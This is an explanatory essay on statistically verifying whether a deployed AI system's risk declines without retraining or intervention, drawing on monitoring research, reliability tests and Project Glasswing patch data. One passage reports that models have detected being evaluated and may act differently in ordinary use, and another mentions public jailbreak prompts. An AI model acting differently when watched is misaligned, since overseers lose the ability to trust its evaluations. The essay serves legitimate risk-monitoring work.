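# Verifying That a Deployed AI System's Risk Is Falling Without Retraining or Intervention

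## What is being claimed when a deployed system's risk is said to fall on its own?

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, dates deployment from the point where an AI system goes into at least partial working operation. By then the developer has usually tested the system under controlled conditions and judged how much harm it could do. After that, the risk can change as conditions change, even if the developer never modifies the system. For instance, vendors may patch software that the system could have helped someone attack, or users may learn which of its answers to distrust.

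Unaided decline is a fall in a deployed system's risk that was not caused by retraining, a new safeguard or any other deliberate action on the system. A developer who could demonstrate such a decline would have a reason to widen access or delay an expensive fix, so the claim needs checking, but there is no standard way to check it. Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, and found that validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring deployed AI in general were still at an early stage. Reliability engineers and statisticians have worked on closely related problems for much longer.

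### Exposure, failure probability and severity

People in finance use "risk" to mean uncertain returns, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes, whereas safety engineers mean the probability of a harmful event together with its consequences. The EU AI Act's definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, is similar to the engineers' and combines the probability of harm with its severity.

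For a system in daily use it helps to split the probability again. Exposure is the amount of use in which harm could occur, counted in sessions, tasks, miles or hours. Failure probability is the chance that one unit of exposure ends in the harmful event under study. Severity is how bad the event is when it happens. Multiply the three and the result is the expected harm over a period:

expected harm = exposure × failure probability × average severity

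Cybersecurity analysts use a similar split. The Factor Analysis of Information Risk framework (FAIR) divides risk into threat event frequency, vulnerability and loss magnitude. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) rate FAIR as the most mature attempt to quantify cyber risk.

Each factor can move while the others stay put. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is general.

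| What changes | Sessions a month | Failure probability | Average loss | Expected incidents | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 100 | $200,000 |
| Exposure falls | 600,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $2,000 | 60 | $120,000 |
| Failure probability falls | 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $2,000 | 50 | $100,000 |
| Severity falls | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $500 | 100 | $50,000 |
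| Exposure doubles while failure probability falls | 2,000,000 | 1 in 16,000 | $2,000 | 125 | $250,000 |

When use drops from 1,000,000 sessions to 600,000, incidents fall from 100 to 60, which gives a regulator who cares about total harm some reason to be pleased. But each session is as risky as before, so incidents will return to 100 if use recovers. The last row shows the opposite case, where incidents rise by a quarter although each session has become safer. In both cases, "the risk has fallen" is true of one quantity and false of the other, so the claim means little unless it specifies whether it refers to total incidents or risk per session.

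Exposure should also be measured in a unit that counts only the use in which the harm could occur. Suppose that all 100 incidents come from 100,000 sessions in which the system runs code on a live network, and that the other 900,000 sessions are harmless chat. Now half the network users leave and chat grows to 950,000 sessions. Incidents fall to 50 and the failure probability per session halves, even though a network session still goes wrong 1 time in 1,000. Exposure in this example should therefore count only network sessions.

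Without intervention, a fixed model's failure probability can fall only if its surroundings change. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) separates what a model is capable of from its propensity to apply those capabilities harmfully. Freezing the weights (the numbers set by training) fixes the model's part in both. Any decline must then come from changes in what users ask for, what they do with the answers, or how well the likely targets can defend themselves.

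### Below a limit, falling, or going to keep falling

People run three claims together when they talk about declining risk, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the risk is below some limit today. Most regulation calls for this claim. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for providers of the most capable general-purpose models, a company sets measurable risk tiers in advance, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. The company is judging the level of risk, so a system with a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 sessions passes at 1 in 10,000 and still passes after the failure probability has doubled to 1 in 5,000.

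A claim that the risk *has been* falling compares two periods. It can be true even if the system is still too risky to run. For example, a failure probability that went from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500 has fallen by 80% but is still twice the limit in the example above. Verifying the claim also takes more data than verifying a claim about the current level of risk, because the evaluator has to know the earlier risk as well.

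A further claim is that the risk *will continue* to fall. Past data alone cannot establish this, because it also depends on the assumption that whatever drove the decline will continue. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) followed a prediction model through nine yearly windows from 2010 to 2018 and compared policies that included leaving the model unchanged. Under that policy, the model's discrimination, meaning its ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, declined gradually after 2012. Poorer ranking isn't the same as harm, but the result is evidence against assuming that an untouched system will hold steady, let alone improve.

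### A falling estimate is not a falling risk

An evaluator estimates a system's failure probability from evidence because nobody observes it directly. Her estimate can fall while the actual risk stays the same.

In the simplest case, this happens because she watches for longer. Suppose she starts by treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then sees only sessions without a failure. After *n* of them, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a belief using data) puts her average estimate at 1/(*n* + 2). That is 1% after 98 sessions and 0.1% after 998. Her estimate has dropped tenfold, though the system's failure probability may have stayed the same throughout. She has learned that the system was probably safer all along than she first assumed, but she has not seen it become safer.

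Jackson and colleagues rightly describe this sort of updating as a strength of Bayesian risk models, which can incorporate benchmark results, red-team exercises (staged attacks on the system) and observed incidents as they come in. But someone who plots the successive estimates may mistake a downward slope for a fall in the risk itself.

Risk estimates can also rise with no change in the model. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps could raise its performance significantly. The model had this capability from the start, and earlier estimates of it were too low. Under the European Commission's chapter, a provider must revisit its risk judgement if evaluation methods improve materially, even if the model has stayed the same.

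Estimates for the worst harms are likely to be far from the actual risk. Past data are sparse or absent for low-probability, high-severity events, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, so assessors may have to rely on expert judgement. A lower estimate from a panel of experts can mean that the risk has fallen, or only that the experts have changed their minds.

### What counts as an intervention

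"On its own" excludes any intervention, not only retraining. Interventions also include editing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), adding a filter on inputs or outputs, banning an account, and removing a tool such as web access. Several of these leave the model itself unchanged, so the boundary has to include the whole system. Jackson and colleagues draw the same boundary for risk modelling, including the tools, the interfaces and the scaffolding, which is the software that surrounds a model and lets it act.

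Legal categories are a poor guide to what counts as an intervention. The European Commission's list of definitions defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. A small edit to a system prompt could easily fall outside that definition and still halve the failure probability. The examples of safety mitigations in the European Commission's chapter are closer to what an evaluator needs. They include filtering, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, and limiting access to vetted users.

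A less obvious item on that list is offering tools that other people can use to reduce the risk. If a software vendor patches its product on its own schedule and the AI system can no longer break into it, the decline in risk is unaided. But if the AI developer gave the vendor the scanner that found the hole, the developer has added a safeguard, so the decline is aided even though nothing inside the system has changed.

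A filter with fixed rules that was running before the period began is part of the system under study, so its presence in both periods doesn't prevent a comparison. Account bans are different because they accumulate. A rule set at launch that removes 1% of abusive users every month will produce a downward trend without any new decision. That trend is better attributed to intervention, because the operator is deliberately removing people from the system. Similarly, if a system keeps learning from use, a fall in its risk due to that learning should be attributed to retraining, whether or not an engineer starts it.

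Monitoring does not count as intervention. Rao and colleagues use the word for any type of measurement, such as tracking or data collection, and reading a log does not change the chance that the next session goes wrong. The EU definition of post-market monitoring also separates monitoring from acting, since the provider collects and reviews experience to identify any need for corrective action, and taking that action is a further step. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that sounds when the average risk so far passes a threshold, after which the operator may retrain or replace the model. If the operator does so, the period without intervention ends. Later log entries describe a different system, and an evaluator who pools the two periods will attribute the effect of the operator's work to the system's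 surroundings.

Monitoring is not passive if users or the model change their behavior in response. Users who know that someone reads their sessions may behave better. Rao and colleagues cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they act differently in ordinary use.

### Stationarity and independence

Almost every method for judging risk from a record of past use relies on at least one of two assumptions.

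Stationarity means that the process producing the data keeps the same probabilities over time. The data for a model that diagnoses respiratory illness isn't stationary, because more patients have flu in January than in July. An error rate from the summer may therefore be a bad guide to the winter even though the model hasn't changed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, also use disease as an example, and add that a disease's symptoms can shift as it mutates or as partly effective vaccines spread.

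Two outcomes are independent if one does not change the probability of the other. Suppose someone posts a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model past its refusals) on a public forum, and 200 people paste it in that evening. The log records 200 failures, but they all have the same cause. An analyst who treats them as independent evidence will be far too sure of the failure rate she calculates.

Cases are "i.i.d.", or independent and identically distributed, when each is independent of the rest and all come from the same unchanging source. Either condition can hold without the other. Podkopaev and Ramdas accept the i.i.d. assumption as arguably reasonable for the data on which a developer measures a model before release, but less realistic afterwards, when conditions tend to drift. They therefore also treat a looser setting in which cases are still independent but the probabilities can change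 from case to case. There they track the running risk, which is the average expected loss over all cases so far. This average responds slowly to change. If the failure probability is 10% for the first 1,000 sessions and 2% for the next 1,000, the running risk at the end is 6%, three times the current failure probability.

Many methods also apply a threshold or an error rate from old cases to new ones. This requires the two sets to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which the cases arrived carries no information. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a deployed system loses this property when its inputs change or when the meaning of its labels changes.

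If a system's failure probability has fallen on its own, the process was not stationary, so its past record is not a simple guide to its future. An evaluator therefore cannot assume stationarity to prove the fall and then assume it again to promise that the lower risk will last. She needs something else to have stayed constant, such as the way incidents are counted, and which constant she needs depends on the method.

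### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a default hypothesis and rejects it only when the data would be unlikely if it were true. For unaided decline, the sensible default is that the risk has not fallen, meaning that the failure probability is at least as high in the later period as in the earlier one. Anyone claiming a decline has to provide the evidence, partly because missing a real decline leaves some unnecessary caution in place, while believing in a false one may lead a developer to relax safeguards that people still need.

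Most existing monitors have a different default, because their designers built them to catch deterioration. Podkopaev and Ramdas start from the hypothesis that the risk has *not risen* by more than a chosen tolerance. Their procedure computes a cautious upper bound on the risk before release and a cautious lower bound on the risk in use, and it raises an alarm once the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance, however often the operator checks. The monitor in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) also tests for a rise, namely whether the running risk has risen above its original level.

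A long silence from such a monitor does not show that risk is falling. Podkopaev and Ramdas class decreases and insignificant increases together as benign, and the alarm is meant to ignore both. Suppose a model had a 10% error rate before release and the tolerance is a rise of 10 percentage points. If the error rate settles at 17%, the model makes 70% more mistakes than before, but the monitor will very probably never raise an alarm. The monitor may also stay silent because it has too little data. Someone has to establish which outputs were wrong, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* notes that such labels are often scarce and expensive for deployed models. With few labels, the bounds are so wide that even a large rise may go unnoticed for a long time.

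To show that risk has fallen, an evaluator has to find that a cautious *upper* bound on today's risk is below a cautious *lower* bound on the earlier risk. Often the same record fails both this test and the reverse test for a rise, so she can't tell which way the risk has moved. For example, suppose incidents drop from 100 to 90 between two equally busy months. If incidents are independent and the underlying risk hasn't changed, chance produces a drop at least that large about one time in four.

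## Why might risk fall when nobody changes the system?

A drop from 100 incidents to 90 is easier to believe if the evaluator can point to something that would have caused it. Because the model is frozen, the cause must lie outside it. People may have learned to protect themselves, vendors may have fixed the software the model could break into, or users may have stopped trusting its bad answers. Other systems may have become just as capable, so this one adds less harm. Or nothing may have become safer, and the riskiest deployments may have dropped out of the count. The overall incident rate can look similar in all of these cases, so the evaluator needs to know what other evidence each cause would leave in the data and what could undo it.

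### Society adapts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI causes harm in stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, that use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Adaptation covers whatever reduces the damage from the point of use onwards, without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread.

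"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates it with spear phishing, the use of fraudulent emails tailored to their recipients. Avoidance makes the harmful use rarer, as when companies keep staff contact details off the web. Defence makes an attempt less likely to work, as when staff have learned to recognise such emails. Remedy limits the damage once an attempt has worked. For example, if a company has planted false documents on its servers, the files a thief steals are worth less.

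Avoidance, defence and remedy roughly match the three factors of expected harm if exposure counts attempts. Avoidance lowers exposure, defence lowers the failure probability and remedy lowers severity. In the case of phishing, avoidance means that the system's logs show fewer requests. With defence, the requests continue but fewer recipients hand over their passwords. With remedy, the thefts continue but the average loss shrinks. The AI developer can see only avoidance in its own logs, which end when the email leaves the system. To detect defence or remedy, it needs figures from the companies under attack. Even those figures may be inconclusive because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, AI's part in a harm is often indirect and diffuse.

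All of this can reverse. Trained staff leave, attackers find a wording that the training didn't cover, police lose interest, and compensation funds run out of money.

Bernardi and colleagues accept that some adaptation is spontaneous, but they think it usually benefits from deliberate effort. Pedestrian deaths in the UK fell partly because pedestrians took more care and partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. If similar measures reduce an AI system's risk, the fall still counts as unaided, as long as the system's developer doesn't supply them.

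The road example can also mislead. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter essay on the same framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing. But it attributes part of the fall to crumple zones, seatbelts and airbags, which are changes to the car. To find out whether 1965 cars became safer without such changes, one would have to track only those cars. Similarly, harm from a developer's products may fall because customers move to a safer new model, while the old model remains just as dangerous for those who still use it.

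### Vendors patch what the model could attack

A model that breaks into computers needs flaws to exploit. Once a vendor has fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, the model can no longer exploit it, even though its weights haven't changed.

Something close to a large trial of this began in April 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave a group of mostly large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting software flaws. It was meant to let defenders search their own code before attackers had a comparable tool.

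According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within roughly a month. Repairing them was slower, especially in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 such flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 (14%). A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

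By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for the open-source work listed 37,966 candidate flaws of all severities. Anthropic had reported 5,087 of them, and maintainers had patched 629 of those, or 12%. The May and November figures cover different severities, but they don't show maintainers catching up. Checking the findings was also slow. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

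Even the number of repairs is in dispute. The security firm VulnCheck counts the fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, which is separate from the dashboard total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 fixes in early November, only 15 more than in September. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and its total rose by half in two months. An evaluator would need to resolve this discrepancy before attributing a fall in risk to patching.

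A patch doesn't protect users until they install it. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes an analysis by the security company Tuskira, which counted about 25 verified flaws a day compared with 1.5 credited repairs. Tuskira estimated that three to five months pass between a private report and a working fix inside a company. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from NIST and two universities, cites earlier findings that companies can need over half a year to patch client software on 90% of their machines, and that about 7% of the 4,080 security fixes in one study did not completely remove the flaw.

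Organisations that repair their own code seem to move faster. OpenAI, which has a similar programme for defenders, reports that human reviewers have marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed across more than 30,000 codebases. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

It is harder to say whether all this reduced attacks. The best evidence so far comes from a study by Mosk (2026). *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares the Glasswing firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. By this comparison, the Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of its earlier level of 1.4%,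 but the *number* of exploited flaws did not change.

That last result matters a lot for a claim of declining risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm used to disclose 1,000 flaws a year, of which attackers exploited 14. Now it discloses 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14. The share has dropped from 1.4% to under 0.6%, though attackers exploit just as many flaws as before. Mosk reads the result more hopefully. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already using when the firm disclosed them, which fits the idea that defenders were reaching flaws before attackers did. And if attackers' tools were improving over the same months, the count could have stayed flat even though patches prevented some attacks. But Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches, so the study supports a claim about discovery and repair much better than a claim about the safety of software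 in use.

VulnCheck's figures are ambiguous in a similar way. It has traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers exploited 2 of them. The other 440 may have been patched in time, or they may never have been much use to an attacker. Garrity's severity figures lend some support to the second explanation. Among the flaws rated by both Anthropic's model and the maintainers, the model classed 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers classed 51.3% that way.

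To get a clearer answer, an evaluator could run the frozen model against both last year's and today's versions of some widely used programs. If patching has lowered the risk, the model should succeed less often against today's versions but as often as before against last year's. The evaluator would then weight each version's results by the number of machines still running it.

The decline in risk might also stop or reverse. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, calls the browser's defects "finite" and expects defenders to find them all. The research that Lbath and colleagues review is mixed. One study found no clear depletion of flaws in mature software, while another found a decline in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. New code also brings new flaws. Attackers can also use a patch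 to locate the flaw it fixes. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, which leaves less time to release and install the fix. The risk to a machine that nobody updates may therefore rise on the day the patch is released.

Anthropic supplied the tool that found these flaws, so any resulting decline in risk is aided for Mythos Preview but unaided for another company's model that could have exploited the same flaws.

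### Users learn its faults

Suppose a system gives a wrong answer in 5% of sessions, and new users act on 40% of the wrong answers. Harm then follows in 2% of sessions. After a few months, the users have learned which answers to check and act on only 10% of the wrong ones. Harm now follows in 0.5% of sessions, although the system is wrong as often as before.

*Always Account for Adaptation*, an essay on how people respond to new threats, argues that people stop relying on what proves unreliable. For example, if attackers plant instructions in websites and it becomes too dangerous to let an AI agent read arbitrary ones, people will restrict it to a list of sites they trust. According to the essay, AI agents are unlikely to be both unreliable and widely relied on.

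Users may not learn to catch a chatbot's errors. A conventional search engine often sends users to other sources, whereas a chatbot answers directly, and Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, suggests that users may be more willing to treat such an answer as authoritative. Users also need feedback to learn. A programmer finds out within minutes that a suggested function doesn't run, but a patient may never discover that advice about a drug interaction was wrong.

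If users are learning, the error rate on a fixed set of test questions stays flat while users correct or ignore more of the errors. Long-standing users should also come to less harm than new ones on the same kinds of task. If a sales campaign then doubles the user base overnight, half the users are new and the decline reverses, with harm rising from 0.5% of sessions to 1.25%. Moving the system to an unfamiliar task could have a similar effect, because what users know about its mistakes in contract law won't help them with tax.

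### Equally capable alternatives spread

Marginal risk is the harm a system adds beyond what people would cause without it, so it can fall when the alternatives improve. Suppose misusers of a closed system cause 100 incidents a month, and would cause 20 with the next-best tool if the system were unavailable. The system adds 80. A year later, someone publishes a free model that the same people could use to cause 90. The closed system now adds 10, although there are still 100 incidents a month.

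Alternatives appear quickly. Lbath and colleagues found that models with openly downloadable weights followed the leading systems within months in how independently they could find and confirm software flaws. Rescorla argues that restrictions can't realistically keep well-funded attackers from using AI, and at best force them to use open models, supply their own computers and accept results slightly behind the frontier.

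To measure the shrinking contribution, an evaluator would track the gap between the system and the best alternative available to a misuser. That gap was wide in the spring of 2026. Mosk reports that on ExploitBench, which tests how well models develop working attacks on software, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and OpenAI's strongest public model scored 40.7. Anthropic expected models with similar skills to be more broadly available soon. As the gap closes, misuse may move to the alternatives. Incidents traced to the original system would then fall with no improvement for victims.

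This sort of decline is harder to reverse than most because nobody can recall an open model after release. But operators of hosted alternatives can withdraw or restrict them, and the original system's marginal risk then goes back up.

A developer deciding whether to keep a system on the market can reasonably ask what difference withdrawing it would make, but this reasoning fails if every developer uses it. Suppose two companies offer equally capable systems. If either withdraws alone, its misusers move to the other, so each can truthfully claim to add almost nothing. If both withdrew, 80 of the 100 incidents might stop. A regulator who oversees both companies should therefore look at the total number of incidents, and so should a hospital deciding how much to spend on security. A change in the world the system is compared with doesn't lower the system's own probability of failure.

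### The riskiest deployments drop out

A pooled failure rate can fall even though no deployment has become safer. Suppose 1,000 companies install the same AI assistant. In half of them, the hazard rate (the chance of a first failure in the next period, given none so far) is 10% a month, perhaps because they let the assistant make payments. In the other half, it is 1%. These rates never change, and every company stops using the assistant after its first failure.

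In the first month, about 50 of the risky deployments and 5 of the safer ones fail, a total of 55 out of 1,000, or 5.5%. The second month begins with 450 risky deployments and 495 safer ones. Because the risky group keeps shrinking faster than the safer one, the average hazard of the remaining deployments falls toward 1%.

| Month | Risky deployments left | Safer deployments left | Expected failures that month | Pooled hazard |
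|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 295 | 475 | 34 | 4.4% |
| 12 | 157 | 448 | 20 | 3.3% |
| 24 | 44 | 397 | 8 | 1.9% |

For month *n* the pooled hazard is

(0.10 × 0.90ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹) / (0.90ⁿ⁻¹ + 0.99ⁿ⁻¹)

where the powers give the fraction of each group still running at the start of the month. The effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If time runs continuously and each deployment has a constant hazard, the pooled hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance of the hazards among the survivors. It stays level only if the survivors are all equally risky.

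In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963), Frank Proschan explained the pattern using records from the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of Boeing 720 jets. When he pooled the times between failures from all the planes, the failure rate seemed to fall the longer a system had run since its last failure. Within individual planes, the data were consistent with a constant rate. The rates differed between planes, and the long intervals came mostly from planes with low rates. This effect doesn't require failed planes to leave the fleet, so risk can also appear to fall when deployments keep running after a failure.

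The fall from 5.5% to 3.3% matters for some decisions. An insurer that covers only the companies still using the assistant in month 12 should expect about 20 failures that month, and would overcharge if it assumed 5.5%. But the fall doesn't support a wider release, because a developer about to sell the assistant to 1,000 more companies of the same mix should still expect 55 failures in those companies' first month.

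It also helps the survivors only to a limited extent. A company that has run the assistant for eleven months without a failure has a 26% chance of belonging to the risky group, down from 50% at the start. That is a sensible reason to inspect other companies first. But if the company lets the assistant make payments, its hazard is still 10% a month, and removing a safeguard would be as unwise as it was on the first day.

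To detect selection, the evaluator has to sort deployments by a feature she knew at the outset, such as whether they handle payments, and then follow each group separately. In the example, the hazard is flat within each group. She can't compare each company's early and late failure rates, because every company leaves after one failure. Sorting won't help if she doesn't know which feature affects the hazard, which may well be usual with a new kind of AI system. If the companies that gave up come back, the original mix returns and the fall reverses at once.

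Selection can also be mistaken for learning. If users who come to harm cancel their subscriptions, the remaining users will be the careful ones, and harm per session will fall even if nobody has learned anything. Following the same users over time can distinguish selection from learning. If the operator shuts down each deployment that fails, rather than the customer leaving, then an intervention caused the fall, as with account bans.

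### Can adaptation keep up?

*Always Account for Adaptation* argues that adaptation is a real source of safety, and that forecasters tend to overlook it by imagining that society won't change in response to a new technology. Its author made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020, when the shelves of a Helsinki supermarket were full and nobody else there seemed worried. A week later the beans had sold out, and most countries went on to respond, many of them aggressively. The author expects something similar with cyberattacks. Most organisations have poor security because attacks have rarely hurt them, so they can make many cheap improvements if the threat grows, and defenders will have AI to help them.

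The essay doesn't claim that people can adapt without losing anything. They might go back to paying in cash, or stop trusting video from strangers. Incidents would then fall partly because people had given up something useful, and a measure of expected harm that counts only incidents would miss that loss. The essay also says its argument could fail if the new capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden.

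The main reply is that society may adapt too slowly. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. By then, some of the damage might be irreversible. Anthropic describes the present as an interim period in which people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly, and Rescorla thinks attackers have the advantage for now. The records that Lbath and colleagues examined don't yet support the worst fears. Disclosures more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably shortened. The time from report to fix had not noticeably shortened either.

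This reply is stronger against claims about total harm than against claims about one frozen system. People may still find better ways to use a fixed model, but the model gains no skills from further training, so even slow patching might catch up with the flaws it can find. Total harm also depends on new models, which can find flaws that earlier ones missed. Firefox's developers had already fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs with the help of an earlier Anthropic model when Mythos Preview found 271 more.

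## How can a falling trend be told from chance?

Any of these causes can lower an incident count, and so can chance. An evaluator who sees fewer incidents this quarter than last must estimate how often she would see such a drop if nothing had changed. To do that, she needs some incidents or some scored failures on test tasks, and if the record has neither, she needs different methods.

### The Laplace test

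The simplest trend test uses only the times of the incidents. If incidents are independent and their rate is constant, each one is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so their average time should be near the middle. If the rate is falling, more of them come early. For *n* incidents in a period of length *T*, the Laplace test measures how far the average time is from the midpoint:

U = (mean incident time − T/2) / (T × √(1/(12n)))

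The denominator is how far chance alone typically moves the average. When the rate is constant, U roughly follows the standard normal distribution and falls below −1.645 about 5% of the time.

If ten incidents occur at months 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.5, 8 and 10.5 of a 12-month period, their mean time is 4.2 months, 1.8 months before the midpoint. Dividing −1.8 by 12 × √(1/120), or about 1.10, gives a Laplace test statistic U of about −1.64. If the incident rate were constant, chance would produce a value at least that low about one time in twenty (a one-sided p-value of 0.05).

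That calculation measures time by the calendar, which is misleading if use has changed. If use halved after month 6, each later month contains half as much exposure as an earlier one. Measured by exposure, the period is 9 units long instead of 12, and the last three incidents move to 6.25, 7 and 8.25. The mean incident time is now 3.85, compared with a midpoint of 4.5, so U is about −0.79 and the p-value rises to 0.21. About half of the apparent trend came from people using the system less.

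Incidents with a shared cause also distort the result. If the four incidents in the first two months all came from one jailbreak, counting them as one incident at month 0.5 leaves seven incidents in total. Even on the calendar clock, U is then about −0.49 and the p-value is about 0.31.

### How large is the trend?

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a fall. For that, reliability engineers often use a power-law model, also called the Crow-AMSAA model, in which the expected number of incidents by time *t* is

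N(t) = a × tᵇ

The incident rate is constant if *b* is 1 and falling if *b* is below 1. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the rate by 2ᵇ⁻¹. The usual estimate of *b* is *n* divided by the sum of ln(T/tᵢ) over the incident times tᵢ.

For the ten incidents on the calendar clock, the estimate is 0.71, which means the rate drops by about 18% with each doubling of time. But the 90% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 1.12, so the record is compatible with anything from a steep fall to a slight rise. On the exposure clock, the estimate is 0.86, with an interval from 0.47 to 1.36.

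The power-law model also has its own test of whether *b* is below 1. On the calendar data it gives a p-value of about 0.11, compared with 0.05 from the Laplace test, because the two tests weight early and late incidents differently. An evaluator who runs both and reports the smaller p-value will mistake chance for a decline too often, so she should choose one test before she sees the data. A power law describes a gradual decline. If a vendor's patch removed most of the risk in one week, comparing the rates before and after that week would describe the change better.

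### Looking more than once

Both calculations assume that the evaluator fixed the length of the period in advance. In practice, people check a dashboard every month, and some will stop and announce a decline the first time the p-value drops below 5%. Each additional check increases the probability that the p-value will fall below 5% by chance at least once.

Podkopaev and Ramdas measured the effect of repeated checking by simulating streams of yes-or-no outcomes, each outcome with a fixed 60% chance of being yes. They calculated a standard lower confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. When they checked it once, at a sample size chosen beforehand, it was wrong about as often as intended. When they kept recalculating it as each stream grew to 1,000 outcomes, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

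The problem is just as bad with fresh data each month. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) simulated 36 months of monitoring for a model that predicts early mortgage repayment, with a separate 95% interval for each month. A single interval contained the true value about 95% of the time, but all 36 did so in only 14–18% of runs, which is close to 0.95^36, or about 16%.

An analyst can compensate by demanding stronger evidence at each look. In Xu's simulation, dividing the permitted error by 36 restored overall coverage to about 95% but widened the intervals by a half to two thirds. This method also requires knowing the number of looks in advance. For an unlimited number of looks, Podkopaev and Ramdas tried halving the permitted error at every look and found that the interval no longer narrowed as data came in.

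A confidence sequence, a series of intervals that stays valid however often anyone checks, avoids most of this drawback. One way to build it is with imaginary bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets in each session that a system's failure probability is above 10%. Each session without a failure multiplies her money by 0.8, and each failure multiplies it by 2.8. If the failure probability is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8 = 1, so she breaks even on average. If the probability is lower, she loses money on average.

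Her chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a result called Ville's inequality. If she does reach $20, the evaluator can reject the idea that the failure probability is 10% or less. The evaluator can test every other possible value the same way, in both directions. The values not yet rejected form a confidence sequence.

### From a test for a rise to a test for a fall

Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on the risk in use exceeds an upper bound on the original risk by more than a set tolerance. The operator splits the permitted false-alarm probability, say 5%, equally between the two bounds. She calculates the upper bound once, from labelled cases scored before release. In one of their simulations, which used 1,000 such cases, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. The lower bound comes from a confidence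 sequence, and she updates it with each newly labelled case.

If the risk has not risen by more than the tolerance, an alarm can occur only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

They tried it on a network that reads handwritten digits, and counted a 10-point increase in errors as harmful. Moving the digit within the frame was the only one of several image distortions that consistently set off the alarm, although it is arguably the mildest to a person. An evaluator therefore has to score the outcomes, because she can't tell from how a change looks whether it has made the system more or less dangerous.

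To test for a fall, she swaps the bounds and claims a decline only if

upper bound on recent risk < lower bound on baseline risk − margin

Podkopaev and Ramdas did not publish this version, but their argument still applies. If the true fall is smaller than the margin, she can make the claim only when one of the bounds is wrong, and the probability of that is again at most 5%. The baseline period is over, so an ordinary bound, calculated once, is enough for it. The recent period is still growing, so its bound must come from a confidence sequence if she wants to check it repeatedly.

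The margin stops her from announcing a real but trivial fall, which any test will detect given enough data. For rare harms, it makes sense to set the margin as a proportion, for example by requiring a fall of at least 10%.

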